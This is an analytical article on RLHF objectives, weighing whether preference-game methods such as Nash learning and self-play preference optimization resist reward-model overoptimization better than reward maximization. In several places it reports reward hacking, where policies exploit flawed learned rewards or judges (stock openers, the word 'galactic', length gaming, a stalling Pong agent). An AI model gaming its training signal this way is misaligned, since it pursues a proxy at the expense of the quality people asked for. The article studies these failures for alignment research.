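# Do preference-game objectives resist overoptimization better than reward maximization?

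## Reward maximization, preference games and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods that adjust a language model using people's comparisons of its responses. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries, for example, than to grade either one. They collect thousands of these comparisons, then train the model to produce more of what raters choose.

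Preference labels don't determine what the model should be trained to aim at. Most developers turn them into a score for each response and train the model to get high scores. A smaller line of research drops the score and trains the model to win comparisons against any other model. Its proponents describe this target as inherently robust to messy feedback. Critics reply that the method still has to predict the outcomes of comparisons nobody has made, and that training can exploit those predictions just as it exploits a score.

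### Scoring each response

The model being trained is a policy, which maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response y a number r(y) and sets

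P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of log 9 (about 2.2) means a 90% chance of winning. The reward model is a neural network that outputs r, and fitting it means finding the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out the standard recipe, the policy π then maximizes

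(average r(y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π‖μ),

where μ is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π shifts weight onto responses that μ rarely gives. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The best policy for this objective has a simple form: π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With a small β, a high-scoring response takes over however rare it was at the start.

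### Playing policies against each other

Preference-game objectives start from a preference function, P(y beats y′), subject only to P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1. For a real population, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) averages this function over responses drawn from two policies, which gives the probability that one policy beats the other. This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive its win probability as their payoff, so the payoffs always add up to 1. The goal is to find the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win probability against any rival is as high as possible.

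There is always a minimax winner, a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half the time against every rival. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) derives this from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the second player can hold them. Because the game is symmetric, that rate must be one half. If one response beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), the minimax winner always gives that response. In other literatures, the minimax winner is called the von Neumann winner, the maximal lottery or the Nash policy.

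In practice, training only gets close to a minimax winner. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) measures the remaining distance with the duality gap, which is the best rival's payoff against a policy minus that policy's own worst payoff. If the strongest rival wins 60% of the time, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gap is zero at a minimax winner. The game usually also includes a KL penalty for each player.

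If a score describes the preferences and the policy is unconstrained, reward maximization and the preference game have the same solution, because the highest-scoring response beats all the others. Constraints on the policy can make the solutions differ even when a score describes the preferences. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first exactly twice the probability of the second. Reward maximization picks the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, for an average score of 0.73. Always giving the third earns only 0.69, yet it beats that mixture by a tiny margin, with probability 50/99.

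### A cycle that no score fits

Strange preferences are where the difference gets large, and they need no strange people. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three raters each have a perfectly consistent ranking of responses A, B and C. The first ranks them C, A, B; the second B, C, A; the third A, B, C. Pick a rater at random, and the row response beats the column response with these probabilities:

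| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 2/3 requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.1, but they always add up to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a win probability of 1/2 for every pair. In a finite sample, random variation then gives one response, say A, a slightly higher score. With a weak KL penalty, the policy ends up giving A nearly always and loses to C about two times in three.

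To find the minimax winner, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins with probability a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3. Since a + b + c = 1, this is at least one half exactly when c ≥ b. The same calculation gives a ≥ c against B and b ≥ a against C. All three conditions hold only at a = b = c = 1/3, where the policy wins exactly half the time against any rival.

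The guarantee covers only winning comparisons, which doesn't ensure that people are satisfied. Each of the three raters still gets their last choice a third of the time.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means that true quality falls, or stops rising, while the learned score or learned win rate keeps going up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the proxies by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

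Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score follows d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

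A small calculation shows how one imperfect score can produce both the rise and the fall. It adapts an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Three responses have true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Suppose the feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest one. Applying the formula for the best KL-penalized policy gives:

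| | Reference policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rare response | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average learned reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true acceptability | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.32 | 3.05 |

Mild optimization mostly moves weight from the mediocre response to the good one. Strong optimization finds the mistake.

Not every imperfect score behaves like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks them all correctly. Errors matter when they favour the responses that optimization moves towards. The curve can also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to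 methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true quality.

Overoptimization is still a problem in 2026, although it matters less for mathematics and code, where developers now mostly train on rewards that a program can check. No such program exists for counselling or fiction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, against Bradley-Terry reward models for 200 steps. The reward score rose throughout, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and its score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of its counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

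Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

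Coverage is the usual measure of how well the data represent a policy's responses. If the compared responses came from the reference policy μ, Huang and colleagues measure the coverage of a policy π by the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses drawn from π. A value of 1 means π gives responses in the same proportions as μ, and large values mean it favours responses that raters seldom saw. In the three-response example, the coefficient rises from 1 to 1.7 and then to 37. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it reaches only 3.05 even when the policy is badly overoptimized. Theorists differ over whether the data must cover one good policy (single-policy coverage), every candidate (all-policy coverage), or one policy paired with every possible rival (unilateral coverage), and the answer depends on the objective.

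### Five meanings of "robust"

Much of the disagreement about preference games comes from the word "robust", which covers at least five properties.

1. Robustness to random label noise. Suppose raters flip a fraction e of their answers at random. Every win probability then moves towards one half by the same factor, 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, the minimax winner stays where it was. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores keep their order too, because they rank responses by average win rate against the sampled responses. With plenty of data, and leaving the KL penalty aside, neither target has an edge.

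2. Robustness to intransitive preferences. The cycle above settles this one. The game has a well-defined answer and the score does not.

3. Robustness to changes in who answers or which pairs they compare. When no score fits exactly, Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. A preference model with unlimited data escapes this, because it estimates each pair separately. A change of raters is another matter: it alters the preferences themselves, and either target can move, by an amount that depends on how sensitive its solution is to small changes.

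4. Robustness to deliberately false labels. An adversary chooses which answers to falsify, so the errors do not average out. If people split 51 to 49 between two responses, flipping two well-chosen labels in a hundred reverses the result. Random flips at any rate below one half cannot do that, given enough data.

5. Robustness to errors of the learned model where data are missing. Here every label may be honest and every rater consistent. The trouble is the model's guess about responses that nobody compared.

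Only errors from missing data count as overoptimization in the usual sense. The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows this clearly. Their gold model always labeled the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise, cycles, disagreement or deliberate falsehoods, but the gold score still fell as optimization continued.

### The claim and the counterclaim

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) say that by treating the problem as a game they "truly eliminate reward models" and are therefore robust to "noisy, intransitive, and non-Markovian preferences". Non-Markovian preferences depend on a whole course of behaviour, not on a sum of separate steps. Part of the paper's argument is that reward maximization is fragile when raters are evenly split between two options, because a minute error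 in a learned score can make the policy always choose one, whereas a minimax winner can mix the two. Munos and colleagues go further and list the potential to avoid reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) among the advantages of optimizing preferences directly.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that training on a single number encourages a policy to push whichever aspect of quality the number is most sensitive to. Their preference model compares responses along three separate dimensions and can represent cyclic preferences. Training rescales each dimension, and a monitor intervenes when one starts to dominate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter policy won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 41.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward model of the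 same size.

The gain is large, but the preference model alone probably doesn't explain it. Umer and colleagues also report results for two older preference-optimization methods, each with a Bradley-Terry model and with the richer preference model, at two sizes. In all four comparisons, the richer model led to longer responses and a lower length-corrected win rate, but a higher uncorrected win rate, which looks a lot like exploitation of a judge that favours length.

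Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) make the counterclaim most directly in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They argue that reward models and preference models are fitted to the same limited comparisons and are unreliable outside them, so optimizing against either moves the policy towards responses that the model overrates. They call this preference hacking when it happens with a preference model. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a fixed dataset may judge the comparisons in their game. In that case, the game no longer uses a reward model's scores but still depends on a learned model.

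A minimax winner wins at least half the time against every rival under the preferences that define the game. If those preferences come from a learned model instead of the true population, the guarantee applies only to the model's predictions. The game then helps little, as the three-response example shows. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned rewards give the rare, bad response predicted probabilities of 52.5% and 57% of beating the other two responses. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and without a penalty the minimax winner gives that response every time.

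Aouad and colleagues' upper bound on improvement suggests the same conclusion. It applies to any policy computed from the comparisons, so in their setting (independent true rewards, with labels that follow those rewards) a policy trained with a game objective could not exceed it either. But the bound does not show which objective would decline after reaching it.

The preference game offers modest protection against overoptimization because a mistaken win probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a mistaken reward score can be arbitrarily high. With a KL penalty of weight β, training can raise the ratio of one response's probability to another's by at most a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a response that started at 2% probability could still rise to nearly 100%.

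## Self-play with a true preference source

The strongest claims for preference games come from Swamy and colleagues, who introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). In the published abstract, they write that it "provably handles non-Markovian, intransitive, and stochastic preferences". The proofs assume that training can query the preference source on any comparison and get a true answer. The experiments met that assumption because a rule written by the researchers answered every query, rather than a learned model with gaps in its data.

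### The algorithm

SPO uses a win rate where reward maximization uses a score. For a model that answers prompts, one round goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the preference source compare each response with all the others.
3. Give each response a reward equal to the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, so that responses with higher rewards become more likely, and start again with the new policy.

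Most of the experiments used simulated robots and compared trajectories, each a whole episode of movement. In these experiments, the researchers kept a queue of recent trajectories, typically ten, and rewarded each new one by its win rate against the queue. They then split that reward equally over the episode's time steps, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

The same response can earn different rewards in different rounds. Take the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and suppose the current policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. A then earns a reward of 0.50, B 0.43 and C 0.57, so training makes C more likely. Once C is common, B earns the most, and once B is common, A does. The policy can keep cycling like this, and the theory is about its average over time.

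### One player instead of two

The usual way to solve a two-player game is to train two policies against each other, each with a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the number of extra wins the best single policy in hindsight would have collected against the same sequence of opponents. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero. Two such learners approach a solution on average, but training two policies against each other is known to be unstable, and holding two large models at once takes a lot of memory.

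Swamy and colleagues show that the second player is redundant. The argument needs only antisymmetry: the two sides' win probabilities in any comparison add up to 1. Start both players from the same policy. Each now faces a copy of itself, so both see the same reward for every response and make the same update. They are still identical in the next round, and so on for ever. One policy playing against itself therefore goes through exactly the same steps as the pair would. (If the learning algorithm is random, the two copies have to share their random draws.)

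Their Theorem 2.3 states that after T rounds the average of all the policies so far is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner, meaning that its duality gap is at most 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the regret. A policy playing itself wins exactly half the time, so the learner's expected total is T/2 wins. By the definition of regret, no fixed rival's expected total against the same opponents could exceed T/2 + Reg(T). Playing those opponents one after another gives the same expected number of wins as playing their average T times, so no rival beats the average policy with probability above 1/2 + Reg(T)/T. By symmetry, the average policy beats any rival with probability at least 1/2 − Reg(T)/T. The duality gap is at most the difference between these two bounds.

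With a standard no-regret algorithm, the gap after T rounds is at most 8H√(log|A|/T), where H is the number of steps per episode, |A| is the number of possible actions at each step, and payoffs run from −1 to 1. For a single choice among three responses, about 1,760 rounds are enough to guarantee that no rival wins more than 55% of the time. The same guarantee for a 100-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need roughly 170 million rounds, so for language models the theorem gives a reason to expect convergence but little indication of how long it will take. The gap shrinks faster, roughly as 1/T, when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin.

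The practical version of SPO returns the checkpoint that did best on validation data, not the average policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a related algorithm, a single selected checkpoint does not inherit the guarantee. In the cycle above, every checkpoint might lean towards one response even though the average is perfectly balanced. Some no-regret algorithms make the last policy converge, and Swamy and colleagues mention one, optimistic mirror descent, as an alternative.

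### What a fitted score misses

Theorem 2.4 shows that, for some preferences, reward-based training cannot produce the minimax winner. The proof uses three responses. A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner gives A, B and C with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and the proof's reward model assigns 1 to B and 0 to the others. The KL-penalized policy therefore gives A and C equally often for every β, whereas the minimax winner gives A two and a half times as often as C.

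Those scores are a simplification. If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit is about −0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. The reward-based method then does worse, because every KL-penalized policy now gives C more often than A. With a weak penalty, the policy nearly always gives B and loses to A 70% of the time.

The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still implicitly assumes Bradley-Terry scores. In this example, the uniform reference policy has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner, so DPO never picks the minimax winner.

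All of this concerns intransitive preferences that the learner knows exactly. No errors from missing data enter the proof on either side.

### The control experiments

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward-based method that used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and network sizes and differed only in the source of its reward. Both methods could query the true preference rule throughout training, and the baseline kept refitting its Bradley-Terry reward model to new trajectories. Swamy and colleagues call this baseline "maximally iterative", and it is much stronger than one whose reward model is fitted only once.

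The simplest test had three options and three groups of raters. One group cares only that option 2 beats option 3, another that 3 beats 1, and the last that 1 beats 2. If these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the minimax winner picks option 1 50% of the time, option 2 30% and option 3 20%. SPO's average choice over 50 million steps almost exactly matched the minimax winner across the group sizes tested, while the reward-based method almost always chose a single option. With the 50/30/20 split, option 2 has the best average win rate, but option 1 beats it 60% of the time.

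A harder version used Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The rule compared where two episodes ended, giving most of the weight to angle and the rest to distance from the centre, up to a threshold of 10. On angle, an episode lost to any that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. Every end point can be beaten, because there is always a slice ahead. Nobody can compute the exact minimax winner, but by symmetry it should spread its end points evenly around the circle and stay well away from the centre. During training, the robot swept out full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the prediction, though only by visual inspection, and it again describes the average policy.

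The next tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. When the rule preferred the episode with the higher true reward, SPO learned as quickly as the reward-based method and sometimes faster. Both methods have the same target in this case, so a better target can't explain SPO's advantage. The likelier explanation is that the reward-based method had a harder estimation problem. It had to infer how much each moment was worth from preferences between whole episodes, which SPO doesn't do. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand up, the reward-based method learned too little for the robot to improve much.

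In the non-Markovian test, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while earning no more than a set amount in the last quarter of the episode. A policy that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times that amount within the limit. SPO consistently exceeded this total and the reward-based method never did, so SPO had learned to go fast early and hold back later.

The baseline that the game beat used a reward model that scored each moment separately and added up the scores. Such a sum cannot express a condition on the total for the last quarter. A reward model that reads the whole episode could, and reward models for language already read the whole response. The result is therefore good evidence against scoring behaviour moment by moment, but it has little bearing on the choice between reward maximization and a preference game for language models.

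### Random label noise

The noise experiment used the same control tasks, with each comparison flipped at a fixed probability. An early version of the paper reported a clear advantage for SPO, which tolerated about 0.1 more flip probability on average before dropping to the reward model's level. It still learned well with 30% of comparisons flipped, a rate at which two independent raters would disagree 42% of the time. But in the revised version of June 2024, SPO only matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others.

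Swamy and colleagues attribute SPO's weaker result to its lack of a reward model, which would average out noise by fitting many comparisons. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose one trajectory truly beats seven of the ten in the queue and another beats five. If 30% of the preferences are flipped, their expected win rates are 0.58 and 0.50, so the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. The random error in each measured win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a single reward is very weak evidence of which trajectory was better. The policy's updates eventually average over many trajectories too, but a reward model can pool all its data on similar behaviour before it assigns a reward.

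Random flips don't change the minimax winner, but they also give SPO no advantage over a fitted score, so the word "stochastic" in the abstract should be read narrowly.

Reward fitting also has its own ways of coping with random noise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, fitted their reward model on the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) changes the loss function, the measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. Call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant C, where z is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. If a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is

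(1 − e)·ℓ(z) + e·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)·ℓ(z) + e·C.

For e below one half, this only rescales and shifts the noiseless loss, so the same reward functions minimize it. The usual Bradley-Terry loss isn't symmetric, but it seems to work well enough given plenty of data. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with labels drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The improvement still followed the same square-root-logarithmic curve, though the fit was slightly worse. Their theory predicts that curve for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

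None of this carries over to deliberately false labels.

### The game or fresh feedback?

SPO differs from the usual method in two ways at once. It aims for the minimax winner, and it keeps querying the true preference source about the policy's latest behaviour, whereas the usual method fits a reward model once and never updates it.

One of Swamy and colleagues' results separates the two differences. When they froze the reward model partway through training, so that it stopped learning from new comparisons, the reward-based method did worse even though its objective hadn't changed. The paper doesn't include the matching run for the game, which would be self-play against a preference model frozen at the same point, or any test on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

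Researchers knew the value of fresh comparisons before anyone applied preference games to language models. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using either a reward model that kept receiving new human comparisons or one that learned only from comparisons gathered at the start. In Pong, training with only the initial comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. They concluded that humans need to keep giving feedback during training.

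More recent evidence from language models points the same way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of ordinary reward maximization, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Each round collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refitted the reward model and trained the policy again. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even beyond that divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which may be because it used more data. But refitting the reward model on only the newest round's comparisons, with no more data than before, also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even without a preference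 game.

Wolf and colleagues found that the gains flattened after about three rounds and that some overoptimization remained after four. When they continued training from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy failed to recover after overoptimizing.

Methods derived from the game can also closely resemble repeated reward-based training. Direct Nash Optimization aims at the minimax winner in theory. The practical form, which Tsai and colleagues reimplemented, runs for several rounds. In each round, it samples responses from the current policy, has a stronger teacher model rate them alongside the teacher's own answer, and runs DPO on the resulting pairs. Three rounds raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, with GPT-4o as both teacher and judge. In a separate set of runs, leaving out the teacher's answers was one of three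 changes that each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. It would be hard to attribute much of the gain from the three rounds to the game.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reward-based training or DPO may also find minimax winners on average, if each batch of comparisons comes from the current policy and the batches are frequent enough. SPO, after all, uses win rates as a reward function and updates them every round. Their guarantee still holds if the policy stays fixed while people label a batch, as long as the batches grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

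They do offer one reason why a learned preference model might stay accurate longer than a reward model. A preference model learns the full table of which responses beat which, and that table stays the same as the policy changes. A reward model learns something closer to each response's win rate against the current policy, which goes out of date. This argument holds for cyclic preferences, but when Bradley-Terry scores describe the preferences accurately, the scores don't depend on the policy and don't go out of date in this way. The full table is also much larger than a set of scores. A thousand responses have 999 independent score differences but 499,500 pairs, most of which no rater will ever see, so a preference model also has to estimate preferences it has no data on.

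Swamy and colleagues left open how to deal with uncertainty in learned preference functions, and researchers were still working on the question in late 2026. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, observe that existing game methods treat the learned preference model as the truth. In their version, the opponent chooses both a rival policy and the least favourable preference function within a set distance of the learned one. On a summarization task, outside AI judges preferred the resulting policy to one from a standard game method in five of six configurations. The formal guarantee holds only if the true preferences lie within the chosen distance of the learned function, which is hardest to know for responses that nobody has compared.

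## Nash learning from human feedback and sensitivity to small changes

Swamy and colleagues query the true preferences during training, but Munos and colleagues follow the more usual practice of fitting a preference model to a fixed set of human comparisons. They then train a policy towards the minimax winner of the game that this model defines, a method they call Nash learning from human feedback. They expect it to be more robust than reward maximization for three reasons: its solution should change smoothly when the mix of raters changes, its preference model should depend less on which responses people happened to compare, and it might avoid reward hacking.

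### Who the opponent is

Every version of the method uses the same training step. The policy π answers a prompt with y, an opponent answers it with y′, and the preference model estimates the probability that y is better. The update makes y more or less likely in proportion to

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where the last term is the KL penalty.

The opponent could be the current policy, which gives plain self-play, or the reference policy throughout, which trains a best response to the starting model. Munos and colleagues don't expect either choice to find the minimax winner reliably. Self-play can cycle without converging, and a policy that beats one fixed opponent may lose to others.

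Nash-MD, named after an optimization method called mirror descent, uses an opponent in between. The opponent gives each response with probability proportional to

π(y)^(1−m) · μ(y)^m,

where m is the mixture weight. At m = 0 this is self-play, and at m = 1 it is best response to the starting model. Suppose there are two responses, and the policy now gives the first one half the time although the reference policy gave it only 2% of the time. With m = 0.125, the opponent gives it 38% of the time.

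Nash-EMA instead plays against a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player keeps responding to the average of the other's past strategies. In a constant-sum game, those averages converge to a solution. Nash-EMA has no such guarantee, because averaging a neural network's weights is not the same as averaging its output probabilities. In later experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the responses of the model trained with Nash-EMA grew longer and filled up with lists.

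### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem for Nash-MD concerns a policy stored as a table, with one exact probability per response. Each round sets the mixture weight to m = ηβ, where η is the step size. It then forms the opponent ν and updates the policy by

new π(y) ∝ ν(y) · exp(η · P(y beats ν)).

Let π* be the minimax winner of the game with the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that

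KL(π*‖new π) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*‖π) + 2η².

In the bound on the distance to π*, mixing in the reference policy multiplies the previous distance by 1 − ηβ, and taking a finite step adds 2η². The proof also produces a term that depends on how π* fares against the opponent. This term never increases the bound, because π* scores at least one half against any opponent once the penalties are counted. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

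This result applies to the last policy, whereas the theorem for SPO applies to the average of all policies so far. The bound also doesn't grow with the number of possible responses, but it depends heavily on the penalty β. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 1.25 million at β = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues used for language models. They trained those models for 10,000 steps. Their language-model version also departs from the theorem by mixing the two policies one token at a time and taking ordinary gradient steps.

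Faster algorithms followed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several with better guarantees for the penalized game, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a method whose error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round without any penalty. For robustness, errors in the preference model matter more than speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes a known preference model, so the theorem doesn't protect against a learned model's mistakes.

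### Does the solution move smoothly?

The smoothness argument uses three types of rater who, as in the simplest test of SPO, each care about only one pair of responses. One type prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2. The type that prefers 2 to 1 makes up 1/3 − e of the population, and each of the others makes up 1/3 + e/2. Indifferent raters split evenly, so the population's preferences form a cycle:

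- 2 beats 1 with probability 2/3 − e/2
- 1 beats 3 with probability 2/3 + e/4
- 3 beats 2 with probability 2/3 + e/4

In a three-way cycle, the minimax winner gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 1/6 − e/2 for one pair and 1/6 + e/4 for each of the other two pairs, so responses 1 and 2 each have probability 1/3 + e/2 and response 3 has probability 1/3 − e.

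If the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted scores follow average win rates, which are 1/2 + e/4, 1/2 − e/4 and 1/2 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Without a KL penalty, the reward maximizer always gives response 1 when e is above zero and response 2 when e is below zero. Moving e from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore switches its answer from response 2 to response 1, but changes each probability in the minimax winner by at most two percentage points. Munos and colleagues conclude that the game's solution is less sensitive to the mix of raters and better aligned with the raters' diversity.

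The link to diversity is weaker than it sounds. When the type of rater who prefers response 2 to response 1 becomes less common, response 3 loses weight, even though those raters have no opinion about it. Response 3 gets its weight by beating response 2, which matters less when fewer people prefer 2 to 1.

The smoothness depends on the cycle. Suppose there are only two responses and the first wins 51% of comparisons. The minimax winner then always gives the first response. If two raters in a hundred change their minds and the figure drops to 49%, it always gives the second. The reward maximizer switches at the same point. This weakens the argument by Swamy and colleagues that a minimax winner can mix two options when raters are evenly split, because it can do so only at exactly 50%, where every policy is a minimax winner.

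A small change in the mix of raters can sharply change the game's solution without changing the reward maximizer's choice. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies minimax winners as a way to choose among AI models, gives an example with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking raters. The English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each 80% of the time. The Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also 80% of the time. When English speakers make up just under half of the population, the minimax winner splits almost all its probability evenly between models 1 and 3. When they make up just over half, it picks model 1 every time. Model 1 has the best average win rate in both cases, so a reward maximizer fitted to equally sampled pairs would choose it both times.

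A minimax winner can change abruptly only where the preferences allow more than one such winner. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) uses a precise version of this rule. If the solution is unique and mixes several responses, small enough changes in the payoffs among those responses leave a unique solution that still mixes all of them. If the solution is a single response with a clear lead, small changes don't move it at all. Likewise, the answer under reward maximization changes only when two responses tie for the highest score. Neither objective is smoother in general, but their ties occur in different places.

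Solutions that move smoothly can take longer to learn, an effect Abe and colleagues measure. Their algorithm learns an unknown game from noisy results by repeatedly drawing a plausible payoff table and playing its solution. The total duality gap over T rounds grows like √T when the true solution is a mixture but only like log T when it is a single response, because small errors keep shifting the probabilities in a mixture but don't change a clear winner.

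A better argument for the game is that small errors in the learned preferences can't greatly reduce the policy's worst-case win rate, even when they change the policy sharply. Suppose every learned win probability is within d of the truth. The minimax winner of the learned game then wins at least 1/2 − d against any rival under the true preferences. In the two-response example, picking the wrong response does little harm, because the policy still wins 49% of the time. By contrast, the reward maximizer in the three-type population loses to one rival about two times in three even if the preferences are known perfectly. But the game's guarantee requires the error to stay within d for every response a rival could give, including those that nobody compared.

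### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty removes the jumps from both objectives. The best reward-maximizing policy is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which changes smoothly with the scores. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the solution of the penalized game in the same form:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β).

The only difference is that a response's win probability against the policy itself replaces its score. For any β above zero, there is exactly one solution. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) shows that this solution also assigns some probability to every response the reference policy could give.

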